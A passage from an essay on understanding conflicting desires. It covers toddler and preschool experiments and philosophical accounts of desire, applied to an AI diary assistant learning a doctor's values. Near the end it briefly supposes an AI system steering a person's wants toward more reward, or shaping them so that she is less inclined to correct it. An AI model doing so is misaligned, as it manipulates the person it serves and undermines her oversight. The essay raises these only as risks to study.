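| 18 months | Broccoli | 26 | 69% |

The younger children mostly gave the experimenter what they liked themselves. The older ones usually gave her what she liked, even when they didn't like it.

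The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Of the 14-month-olds, 68% gave the experimenter nothing, which left only eight children in the most important group. Among the 18-month-olds who saw her enjoy the broccoli, the younger half did no better than chance, while the older half had an error rate of only 8%. Repacholi and Gopnik considered whether the children just wanted to see her smile again, but thought this unlikely because the children seemed more entertained by her disgust.

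Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, cite two later studies as further evidence of a change between 14 and 18 months. Some well-known experiments on what toddlers understand about beliefs, however, have failed to replicate. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original materials and the participation of two of the original researchers. They found no sign that the children anticipated what a person with a false belief would do. *Actions do not speak louder than words* reports failed replications of another belief task, in which toddlers had to interpret an adult's ambiguous request, as they did in the broccoli experiment. These failures aren't direct evidence against the result about tastes, but they are a reason to want a large replication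 of it.

Older children's own wants can still interfere when they choose for someone else. In *Preschoolers' understanding of others' desires*, children had to pick a gift for their mother when she wanted something different from what they wanted. Three- and four-year-olds did worse than five-year-olds. Children at all three ages chose better if they had already got what they wanted, so their own wants, rather than a failure to understand hers, probably caused some of their mistakes.

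### States of mind or good outcomes

Psychologists disagree about what young children understand when they pass such tests. Josef Perner and others argue that before about age four, children have no concept of a desire as a state of mind and think only about which events are good or bad. A toddler can pass the broccoli test this way because the experimenter eating broccoli and the toddler eating it are different events, so one can be good and the other bad.

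This way of thinking fails when two people want incompatible things. Suppose Susi and Tom share a boat, and she wants it to go to a tree while he wants it to go to a house. If the boat goes to the tree, that single event would have to be both good and not good. Perner holds that children can understand this only once they see that each person has a point of view. They should therefore begin to understand incompatible desires at about the same time as false beliefs.

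Two early experiments supported him. Lichtermann (1991) told children about two characters who wanted to go different ways at a river junction. The river took both characters the same way. Children could tell that the character who wanted to go that way was happy, but when the two shared a boat, children often said that the other character was happy too. They made this mistake less often when each character had a boat. Moore and colleagues (1995) had three-year-olds play a jigsaw game against a puppet called Fat Cat, in which the colour of a card decided which box the players could take pieces from. When the child and Fat Cat needed different colours, the child tended to say that Fat Cat wanted the colour the child needed.

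In *“This way!”, “No! That way!”*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) thought that these tasks were harder than necessary. Moore's players had to work out which piece was missing, which box held it and which colour opened the box. In Lichtermann's story, the second character might have been happy just to travel with the first. Rakoczy and colleagues had toy figures quarrel out loud about where the boat should go. The wind then blew it one way, and the experimenter asked what each figure had wanted and whether each was now happy or sad.

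The 24 three-year-olds were nearly perfect at saying what each figure wanted and fairly good at saying how each one felt. The children did no worse when the figures shared a boat than when each figure had its own, so Lichtermann's result did not replicate. Yet they nearly always failed the standard false-belief test, in which a boy puts his cake in a cupboard, his mother moves it while he is out, and the child being tested must say where the boy will look for it.

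In another experiment, 32 three-year-olds encountered a quarrel over which of two stickers should go into a shared book. The outcome depended on a marble rolled down a tube. In one version two toy figures quarreled, and in the other the child argued with a puppet.

| Task | Number of 32 children who passed | Number expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Where two toy figures each want the marble to go | 19 | 8 |
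| Where the child and the puppet each want it to go | 18 | 8 |
| How two toy figures each feel afterwards | 13 | 8 |
| How the child and the puppet each feel afterwards | 13 | 8 |
| Where a boy with a false belief will look | 10 | 16 |

Taking part in the quarrel made little difference, so the child's own involvement probably doesn't explain why Moore's game was so hard. Many of the children still failed, usually by giving one correct answer and one wrong one, which meant they attributed the same want or feeling to both characters.

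Priewasser and colleagues (2013) objected that children can pass these tests by thinking about one character at a time. They preferred a game in which children filled a stand with beads, taking each bead either from a common pot or from another player. Either move gains one bead, so stealing makes sense only to a child who keeps in mind that the other player wants to win too. The children who stole tended to pass false-belief tests, as Perner's view predicts.

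Proft, Hoss and colleagues (2021), in *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?*, tried to reconcile these results by testing 81 three-year-olds, who raced a puppet to a finishing line. In some games, a spinning wheel let either the child or the puppet move. In others, it let either the child alone or both of them move, so the child had to consider what the puppet wanted to see why moving alone was better. In both kinds of game, the children were better at saying what the players wanted than at ascribing beliefs. But when they could set the wheel themselves in the competitive game, they had trouble choosing the outcome that held the puppet back. They may not have understood the advantage or may have been too polite to take it.

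Desires for bad things provide another test, because a child who thinks only about what is good should find them puzzling. In *Children Understand Subjective (Undesirable) Desires Before they Understand Subjective (False) Beliefs*, Schünemann and Schidelko found that young children had no more trouble with wicked desires than with neutral ones, and were better at reasoning about desires than about beliefs.

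Most of this evidence goes against Perner's claim that the two kinds of understanding develop together. It is less decisive about whether three-year-olds think of desires as states of mind. A child could think that the trip to the tree is good for Susi and bad for Tom without thinking about anybody's mind. Children in the boat and sticker experiments were also never asked whether both characters could get what they wanted. These experiments show that three-year-olds can ascribe incompatible wants to two people, but a child could do that without noticing that they are incompatible.

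### Wanting and not wanting the same thing

Conflict within one person seems harder to grasp. Rostad and Pexman (2015), in *Preschool-aged children recognize ambivalence*, tested 20 four-year-olds, 20 five-year-olds and 20 adults. In one story, a puppet called Michelle wants candy because her sister has brought home her favourite lollipops, but also doesn't want it because the last time she ate candy she had a stomach ache for two days. The child had to show what Michelle was thinking by putting pictures into a thought bubble. The right answer was to put in only the two pictures that showed wanting candy and not wanting it.

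Rostad and Pexman ran a similar study in 2014, in which children heard long descriptions of several ready-made thought bubbles and then chose one.

| Age | Correct in 2014 | Correct in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 45% |
| 5 | 52% | 84% |
| 6 | 83% | Not tested |
| 7 | 88% | Not tested |
| Adults | 100% | At least 96% |
| Guessing | 33% | 10% |

Of the four-year-olds tested in 2015, ten got every conflict story wrong and eight got every one right, a sharp division that the group's average doesn't show. Across both age groups, children were right 81% of the time when a puppet wanted candy and didn't want chips, but 64% of the time when it both wanted and didn't want the candy. Children therefore had more difficulty when the want and the aversion were directed at the same thing, beyond any difficulty with keeping two wants, or a want and an aversion, in mind.

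Small changes in method shift the age at which children succeed by years. Rostad and Pexman describe a 1993 study by Bennett and Galpert in which only 11-year-olds accepted that someone could want and not want to go to a party at the same time. Choe, Keil and Bloom (2005) found that seven-year-olds could recognise such a state when choosing from thought bubbles, but not when describing it in their own words. In the 2015 stories, the experimenter stated both wants and the reasons for them, so the children had to accept and represent the conflict but not discover it.

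These experiments also asked about characters, not about the children's own wants. Research on mixed feelings comes closer to children's own experience. *Pubertal development of the understanding of social emotions* reviews a study that asked children aged 3 to 11 for situations that would make them feel two emotions at once. Five-year-olds denied that this was possible, and one said you would have to be "two different people". Children aged 6 to 8 first described one feeling quickly following another, and later two similar feelings at once, such as happiness and excitement. Children could not describe feeling happy and sad at the same time until they were 10 or 11.

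The gap between ages 5 and 10 may reflect a difference between wants and feelings, or between recognising an example and inventing one. A child who can't describe a mixed feeling may still have it. A five-year-old who keeps reaching for a lollipop and pulling back her hand seems conflicted, whatever she says about it.

### What a choice leaves out

In these experiments, the children learned about conflicts from evidence that a record of choices would not contain. A learner that saw only where the boat went would learn nothing about what Tom wanted, because the evidence for that was in the quarrel. If Michelle took a lollipop, the learner would record that she likes candy but miss the stomach ache, so it might not offer her a sweet she could eat without getting ill.

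Behaviour around a choice, such as hesitation, is an imperfect sign of conflicting wants. When Choe and colleagues showed adults a video of a person who glanced longingly at something and hesitated, 85% recognised the conflict. Only 65% did when shown still pictures with a description of the person's expressions. Response times are a poor guide too. When Nielsen and Rigotti forced people to choose, people took 7.9 seconds over pairs they had said they couldn't rank and 7.4 seconds over pairs they had ranked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

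Asking the same question twice is more promising. If we count every reversal between Nielsen and Rigotti's two sets of questions as a hidden gap in someone's preferences, the share of comparisons with a gap rises from 2–3% to 16%. The 16% figure is probably too high, because some reversals must be mistakes or changes of mind. But developers whose data contain only forced choices could repeat some of the questions, find the pairs on which people often reverse themselves, and let them decline to rank those pairs.

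Forced choices may still be useful. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that for simple gambles they approximate people's tastes fairly well. It is unclear whether the same is true of letters. Letters differ in more ways than two sums of money do, which should make them harder to rank. But the very high rates of "don't know" in the gamble experiments came from hidden amounts and long formulas, which letters don't have.

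The experiments also don't show what an assistant should do when the woman says she can't rank two policies. She might need more information, be tired, object to the question, or have no ranking. Asking her why she can't decide would often reveal which of these is true, since she, unlike a three-year-old, can usually explain.

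## Philosophical accounts of how wants form and come into conflict

People who can't decide between two options often explain why by describing how they came to want each one. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how wants form and how people recognise that two wants conflict.

The accounts are easier to compare using a single case. Hannah, a junior doctor, wants a career in transplant surgery, and a hospital three hours away has offered her six years of training with many nights on call. She also wants to raise children in the town where her partner and parents live. An AI system keeps her diary, so it has a record of every extra shift she accepted and every family dinner she missed.

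### Desires shaped by reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, describes a mind in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* as an agent that plans according to its desires and a simple process that edits those desires. The process compares how much the agent desired an event with the reward the event brought. In people, reward is a brain signal that rises when they eat while hungry and falls when they are in pain. If the agent's desire for an event was 10 and the reward was −5, the process lowers the desire. The process doesn't understand the event, so it may just adjust the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

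In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning a fact from gaining a desire. If a colleague tells Hannah that transplant surgeons earn more than she thought, her decision may change, but her desires stay the same. If she assists at a transplant and finds it thrilling, she gains a new desire.

On this account, Hannah wants to operate on patients, not to get reward, although reward explains how she came to want this. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly describes reward as strengthening the thoughts that came before it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that human values are concepts covering situations in which people have received rewards, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake.

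Byrnes expects this process to produce conflicts because Hannah hasn't thought through how all the parts of her life affect one another, and the editing process works on one thought at a time. The training post may therefore appeal to her strongly when she pictures the operating theatre and very little when she pictures a child's bedtime without her. She recognises the conflict when she thinks about the plan in both ways. Byrnes thinks such inconsistencies can shrink over time but may not.

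In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin asks whether an AI system should learn the reward function behind a person's desires. He defines this as her innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable when she learns. Food and some social interactions have positive values, and injury has a negative one. Books, sports and particular friendships are not included, because people have to learn to value them. The reward function is fundamental because a person learns her other values from it, and those values depend on her circumstances.

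Butlin's test is whether a high-reward life would be good for the person living it. Such a life would probably include enough food, close relationships and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and skill, since some researchers think progress in learning is itself rewarding.

The main objection is that such a life might not be the one Hannah wants. Her innate reward function doesn't refer to surgery or her partner. If a laboratory job and a different partner would bring more reward, a system that aimed at reward would have reason to steer her towards them. Butlin also raises the possibility that a life of direct brain stimulation would count as high-reward. He also worries that people seem to learn values through several systems in the brain, which may have different reward functions. In that case, Hannah's conflict could continue at the level of reward, and finding the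 source of her desires would not resolve it.

These objections count more against reward as a target than against Byrnes's explanation of where desires come from. People also care about how their desires change, which the target of maximizing reward leaves out. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. Hannah might avoid looking after a friend's baby because she suspects it would make the training post less attractive to her. Yet people often welcome other changes in their desires as they get older.

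### Learning from experience what matters

Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) treats the effect of experience on desire as a kind of reasoning, in which people learn what matters the same way they learn facts, by generalising from cases. Someone tries an activity several times, finds it satisfying or disappointing, and takes her pleasure or displeasure as evidence of whether activities of that kind are worth pursuing. Millgram argues that people need this ability because someone who could only work out how to achieve her existing ends would be lost in unfamiliar circumstances, where those ends might give her little guidance.

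Hannah could spend six months on a transplant ward and a summer with her sister's children. She might find that she mainly enjoys working in a close team, which she could also do at her local hospital. She might also learn how much each life matters to her compared with the other. Millgram has argued that people often become able to compare two goods by deliberating about them and living with them, so they don't need a common measure beforehand. Someone who cannot rank two options today may therefore be able to rank them later because she has learned something, and not only because she has made the kind of commitment to one option that Chang proposes.

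In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) connects a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of the reward to come and corrects it after each step. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, which gives a reward of 1. If the sound had a value of 0 and nothing of value follows the cheese, a full correction raises the sound's value to 1, and from then on the mouse expects something good when it hears the sound. In the usual theory, the mouse both learns from reward and tries to maximise it. De Font-Reaulx separates these two roles, arguing that reward is evidence about a further quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. This explains why someone can want a doughnut, read that it contains 600 calories, and want it less before taking a bite.

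The obvious difficulty is that a train's arrival can show whether Hannah was right to predict it would be late, but it is less clear what could show that surgery matters as much as she concluded from six enjoyable months. De Font-Reaulx replies that basic value is whatever quantity plays a certain role in a person's motivation. A man could organise his life around holiness, for example, even if nothing were holy. This explains Hannah's behaviour without assuming that values exist independently of her, but it leaves open whether her conclusion could be correct.

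Experience can also mislead systematically. In de Font-Reaulx's model, a mind that should be estimating the value of healthy eating never reaches the right estimate if its reward signal tracks sugar. *Pleasure and Desire* proposes that pleasure carries information about adaptive value (roughly, what helps an organism survive and reproduce). This information may be poor evidence about whether surgery is worth six years of Hannah's life.

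Even so, as Millgram's account describes, people do revise what they pursue after trying it, and they usually think of this as finding something out. The account's practical limit is that Hannah cannot try out thirty years of each life.

### Working towards a value not yet grasped

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard considers values that a person cannot fully understand before she has changed. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. The student can't yet say what is so good about it, since that is what she hopes to learn. A student who only wanted a high grade would already understand what she was after. Callard calls the student who wants to love the music an aspirant, someone who acts on a reason she knows is incomplete and expects to have a better one later.

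Hannah may want children in this way. She gets bored after an hour with her nephew, but she keeps visiting because she wants to become someone who enjoys a child's company. Her interest in family life is weak if we judge it by how much she enjoys it now, but as an aspiration it could be one of the most important things about her.

Callard also distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In the first, a person values two things but circumstances prevent her from having both. In the second, caring about one thing makes it hard to appreciate the other at the same time. A quiet evening at home may seem like wasted time to Hannah when she thinks as a surgeon, but like the reason for having a job at all when she thinks as a future parent. She cannot weigh the two from a neutral position, so a single decision won't remove the conflict. Callard thinks a person resolves such a conflict gradually, by working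 to become someone who sees things in one of the two ways.

A critic can object that people could justify almost any change in their own values this way. A recruit to a cult also starts with a vague sense that there is something to learn and ends up certain that he was right to join. Callard can answer that an aspirant does much of the work herself and can discover that she was wrong, whereas a cult prevents its recruits from finding this out. The difference is real but easier to see afterwards. An observer who met the student and the recruit in their first week might not be able to tell which one was learning to value something worthwhile.

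### Wants that depend on beliefs about means

Many wants are much easier to explain, because people want one thing as a way to get another. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that this structure lets a system infer wants that a person has never shown in her behaviour. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. Similarly, if Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help, a system can infer that she wants the vaccine.

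He calculates the value of an outcome o by adding its value for its own sake, r(o), to its effects on the other outcomes the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

In the simplest version, the impact on an outcome x works out as

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

where P is the probability as the person sees it. Suppose that Hannah doesn't value the training post for its own sake. Becoming a transplant surgeon and having a settled family life are each worth 100 points more to her than not doing so. She believes that the post would raise her chance of becoming a surgeon from 30% to 60% and lower her chance of a settled family life from 80% to 55%. The post is then worth 30 − 25 = 5 points to her.

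A colleague who cares little about either outcome might also value the post at 5 points, because it pays slightly better than his present job. Both would accept it, and a reward function that recorded only their totals would be the same for both. But suppose the hospital offers fewer nights on call, and Hannah believes her chance of a family life would then stay at 80%. The post would now be worth 30 points to her and still about 5 to him. A system that also represented her reasons for valuing the post would have grounds to ask the hospital about its rota.

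Hannah's conflict could also rest on a mistake. If trainees at the hospital settle down as often as other doctors, the 25-point loss exists only in her beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do in such cases. His example is a man who smokes only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health, so helping him get what he wants means helping him smoke. Correcting Hannah's belief seems easier to defend than secretly acting on what she would want if she knew better, because correcting it lets her decide for herself.

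Knowing the reasons behind a want also helps when the world changes. Sotala describes an old rule in American law that a landowner controlled everything above his land. Aeroplanes made the rule unworkable, and Congress declared the airways public. A record showing only that people favoured the rule would not show that landowners would lose very little by giving up the upper air.

The formula needs a list of the outcomes a person cares about, which may be very hard to produce. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that most values are implicit, so people can't state them, and that the relevant considerations multiply once anyone starts listing them. The formula also takes the values at the end of the chain as given. If Hannah wants both surgery and a family for their own sake, the formula can describe the conflict but not explain how it arose. De Font-Reaulx himself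 now questions this picture. In 2026 he argued that nothing is simply an end or a means, because every motive is an attempt to track basic value.

### Goals people read into their own past

People may also infer what they want from what they have already done. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposes that many values arise when a person looks back at her behaviour, asks what goal a consistent agent would have had if it had behaved that way, and then adopts that goal. The goal may be fictitious at first, because nothing so definite guided the behaviour at the time, but it becomes real when she acts on it. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a person performing reward learning on herself.

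For instance, Hannah may have taken her first night shifts only because the ward was short of staff. After a year of them, she concludes that surgery must matter a great deal to her and starts planning her life around it.

There is some evidence that choices change wants. In a type of experiment that psychologists have used for more than 60 years, people rate several options, choose between pairs of them, and rate them again (Lee and Holyoak 2024). The gap between the ratings of two paired options is typically larger after the choice. Part of this increase may be statistical. Ratings are noisy, and a choice is further evidence of what the person already preferred, so the later ratings can move apart even if her preferences stay the same. Lee and Holyoak nevertheless call the effect highly robust. The effect fits Benson-Tilsen's proposal but does not show that people infer a goal and adopt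 it.

Benson-Tilsen himself raises the most serious objection, that the same behaviour fits many goals. Infants take a special interest in snakes, and many adults fear them. Perhaps people notice their own interest and conclude that snakes are dangerous, but they could just as well have concluded that snakes are good to eat. Without a rule for choosing between interpretations, the proposal could explain almost anything. Some evidence also counts against it, since people who have done something good sometimes feel free to do something worse next.

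The proposal suggests a risk for value learning. Hannah's record of night shifts could mean that she puts surgery first or that she was saving for a house near her parents. If the diary system told her that her career came first, she might adopt that goal and make the statement true.

Whether Hannah would be better off if she were more consistent depends partly on what consistency means. In *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022), Benson-Tilsen distinguishes measuring how far a mind falls short of perfectly efficient agency from looking at what its parts can do together. The time Hannah spends preparing for two different lives is partly wasted by the first measure, but by the second it may have given her more skills and closer relationships than either want alone would have.

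### Why a rejected desire can survive

Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought that ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). In *Ethical consistency*, first published in 1965, he compared conflicts between desires with conflicts between beliefs.

Suppose Hannah believes that her training starts in September and also that it starts in January. Once she notices that these can't both be true, she has reason to doubt each. When she checks the letter and reads "September", she completely gives up the belief that it starts in January, though she may be sorry that she has less time to prepare.

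Her desires are different, because finding out that the training would keep her away from home gives her no reason to think that either desire was a mistake, and she may feel both more strongly. If she takes the post, she may still want a settled life and regret not having it. She may also act on that desire later if circumstances change, for example if her local hospital opens a transplant unit. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect, because an obligation can still bind someone who decides not to act on it.

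Lauren Ashwell's *Conflicts of Desire* points out that people ordinarily think of desires as forces that push and pull against one another, but standard theories in the philosophy of mind assume that a person's mental states produce a single, consistent set of dispositions to behave. If a person's desires are separate forces, a system that learns from their choices can tell only which desire was stronger on each occasion. A weak desire with no opposition and a strong one that barely outweighed another could lead to the same choice.

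Williams's main moral example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon the fleet he commands. *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason* (Fives, 2024) sets out the argument that he cannot have had both a duty to sacrifice her and a duty not to. If he had both duties, he ought to do both things, but that is impossible, and nobody ought to do the impossible. The argument fails if two separate duties don't imply a duty to do both things. Desires don't combine in this way. Hannah wants to be in the operating theatre on Christmas Eve and wants to be at her parents' house, but it doesn't follow that she wants to be in two places at once.

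Fives objects that Williams needs a further step, because even if people do feel regret about a reason that was outweighed, it doesn't follow that they should. One possible answer comes from Smithies and Weiss, who argue in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action* that feelings of attraction and aversion themselves give people reasons to act. On this view, if Hannah still feels drawn to her home town, she still has a reason to go back, although it was not strong enough to decide the matter. Critics who think a feeling can outlast the reason for it will not accept this answer.

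A value learner doesn't have to settle that dispute, because regret is evidence that a want has survived whether or not the regret is appropriate. But the learner would be wrong to treat regret as proof of a bad choice, since Hannah might regret something important whichever life she chose.

### Wants about wants

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals because they have wants about their own wants. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. According to Frankfurt, a person acts freely when she acts on a desire she wants to act on.

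Hannah is attracted to surgery partly for its prestige, and she wishes she cared less about prestige. She is glad of her interest in patients. She recognises a conflict within her ambition by asking which of its sources she wants to act on. If she turned down the post and found she missed only the prestige, she might feel relieved.

This does not settle Hannah's choice if she is equally glad to want a surgical career and a family. Swindell (2010) explains that ambivalence in Frankfurt's sense occurs when someone reflects on a desire and cannot form a view on whether she wants it to move her. Wanting two things that she cannot have together is therefore not enough to make Hannah ambivalent. She could be ambivalent about prestige even if she had no other plans for her life.

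Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a want about a want is still only a want. If an addict's desire for the drug has no special authority, it is unclear why his desire to be rid of that desire should have any. Appealing to a third want, about the second, raises the same question. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is wholehearted, that is, satisfied with a desire and with no interest in changing her attitude to it.

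People can sincerely endorse or disown a desire because of pressures they would reject if they understood them. A woman whose family taught her that ambition is selfish, for example, might sincerely wish she had none. Endorsement is therefore doubtful as the final authority on what a person values, but it is still useful evidence. A system that had data only on how often an addict took a drug would get his values badly wrong if he wished he didn't want it.

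### Plans that have to fit together

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) distinguishes desires from intentions. A desire can influence what someone does, but an intention normally settles it. Intentions therefore have to meet two standards that desires don't. A rational person's intentions must be jointly achievable as far as she knows, and if she intends an end, she must also come to intend the means she believes necessary.

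Hannah can rationally want to be on call and at her parents' house on the same evening, but she cannot rationally intend both. She may have had both desires for years and only recognise the conflict when she tries to schedule them. Once she intends to take the post, she can stop considering jobs in her home town unless something important changes, so she doesn't have to reopen the question every week.

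Bratman discusses the objection that plans can be consistent but foolish. If forming an intention gave Hannah a new reason to carry it out, she could make a bad decision reasonable just by making it. Bratman denied that intentions create reasons in this way. He thought they deserve some stability because people cannot constantly reconsider everything, but that it can be irrational to stick to a plan when there is good reason to reconsider it. Hannah can therefore use his account to conclude that she must give up one of two incompatible intentions, but not to decide which one.

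The account also barely covers wants that never become intentions. If Hannah stopped planning family dinners because she expected to cancel them, her diary would contain no conflict, even though she might miss the dinners very much.

### Provisional wants and correctable systems

In a 2023 essay on human wanting, Benson-Tilsen lists dozens of ways wants differ. Some are logically inconsistent, such as wanting the highest status and also wanting to spend time with people of higher status. Others are implicit. For example, someone who wants to paint three rows of five apples wants to paint fifteen apples, even if she never counts them. Wants can also be incomplete, as when a person wants to listen to Shostakovich but has no view about what should happen in the Andromeda galaxy next century.

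Above all, wants are provisional, meaning that people may revise them. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a powerful AI system that serves human wants must be correctable. He thinks every part of the system must be correctable, since any part could affect what the person and the system pursue together. This leads to a paradox, because someone might want to change the system in a way that prevents later corrections. He thinks the system should warn the person and then allow the change.

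Hannah's wants could be inconsistent in Benson-Tilsen's sense. Many surgeons have both a career and a family life. But Hannah may want to be available to the hospital at any hour and also to be a parent whom the hospital can never call away. No rota could satisfy both wants. She might not notice the contradiction until the diary system prompted her to decide what to do about a particular night, and she might then revise one of them. A system that had already committed to either want, or to both, would make that revision harder.

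The argument that systems should be correctable because people's wants are provisional is persuasive up to a point, but the person making the corrections also has conflicting wants. Suppose that after a successful operation on Monday, Hannah tells the system to accept every extra shift. After lunch with her family on Sunday, she tells it to decline them all. A system that always followed her latest instruction would be perfectly correctable, but it could still leave her with neither the training she needed nor the time at home. Correctability keeps the system from treating her wants as settled too early, but it doesn't determine what the system should do between corrections.

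Some corrections also come too late. If the system helps Hannah spend her thirties in the wrong city, changing its instructions later won't give her those years back. And a system that influenced her wants could remain open to correction while making her less likely to want to correct it.

### What each account would have a system learn

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that a preference-based approach dominates both the theory and practice of AI alignment. Most of the philosophical accounts imply that a system should learn more than preferences. The next table applies these accounts to Hannah, assuming she has accepted most of the extra shifts available to her.

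| What the system tries to infer | Who supports or considers it | What it might conclude about Hannah |
|---|---|---|
| Current choices | Standard reward learning | Work comes before family |
| The reward behind her desires | Butlin, as a possible target | She needs absorbing work and close company, from any source |
| What experience has taught her | Millgram | She has tested her interest in surgery much more than her interest in family life |
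| Values she is working towards | Callard | Her visits to her nephew matter more than she enjoys them |
| The ends behind her wants, and her beliefs about means | De Font-Reaulx | She would value the post much more with fewer nights on call |
| Wants that survive a choice | Williams | She still wants a settled life and would welcome a chance to return |
| Wants she endorses | Frankfurt | Interest in patients should count for more than prestige |
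| Her plans | Bratman | She has not yet made room for both lives, so one plan must change |
| How she revises her wants | Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen, as explanations of change | Her wants will probably change with practice, and she may reject some of the changes |

Current choices are the easiest to observe, but they can misrepresent even simple wants. Sotala describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get only two, although they understand the rule. A system that learned from their choices alone would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

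Inferring the reward behind a desire is harder, and mistakes could be worse. A system that misread Hannah's choices might book too many shifts, while one that set out to maximise her reward could disregard what she was trying to do with her life. Reward still seems useful as evidence because it could help predict which of her desires will fade after a year on the ward.

The system has more reason to follow endorsed wants, but it would usually have to ask about them, and the answers could reflect family pressure or a bad week. It could ask again at intervals and record Hannah's reasons. If she gave up surgery because she believed that surgeons never see their children, the system could show her evidence that some do, but that evidence would be irrelevant if she gave it up because she had stopped enjoying it.

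The most ambitious aim is to learn how Hannah revises her wants. A system that knew how her wants tended to change could avoid holding her to a preference she had outgrown. But it would also need to know which changes to respect. Experience, reflection, exhaustion and clever persuasion can all change a want, and a system that could predict these changes might also be able to cause them. Taken together, the accounts of Millgram, Callard and Frankfurt suggest that a change deserves more respect if the person learned something, did much of the work herself and endorses the result, but each of these conditions is hard to verify from a diary.

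*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good human secretary would tell Hannah that the two plans clash, find out whether the hospital could change the rota, and leave the decision to her. The secretary could do this without knowing where either want came from, but to recognise which clashes mattered to Hannah, she would need to know something about Hannah's wants that the diary does not record.
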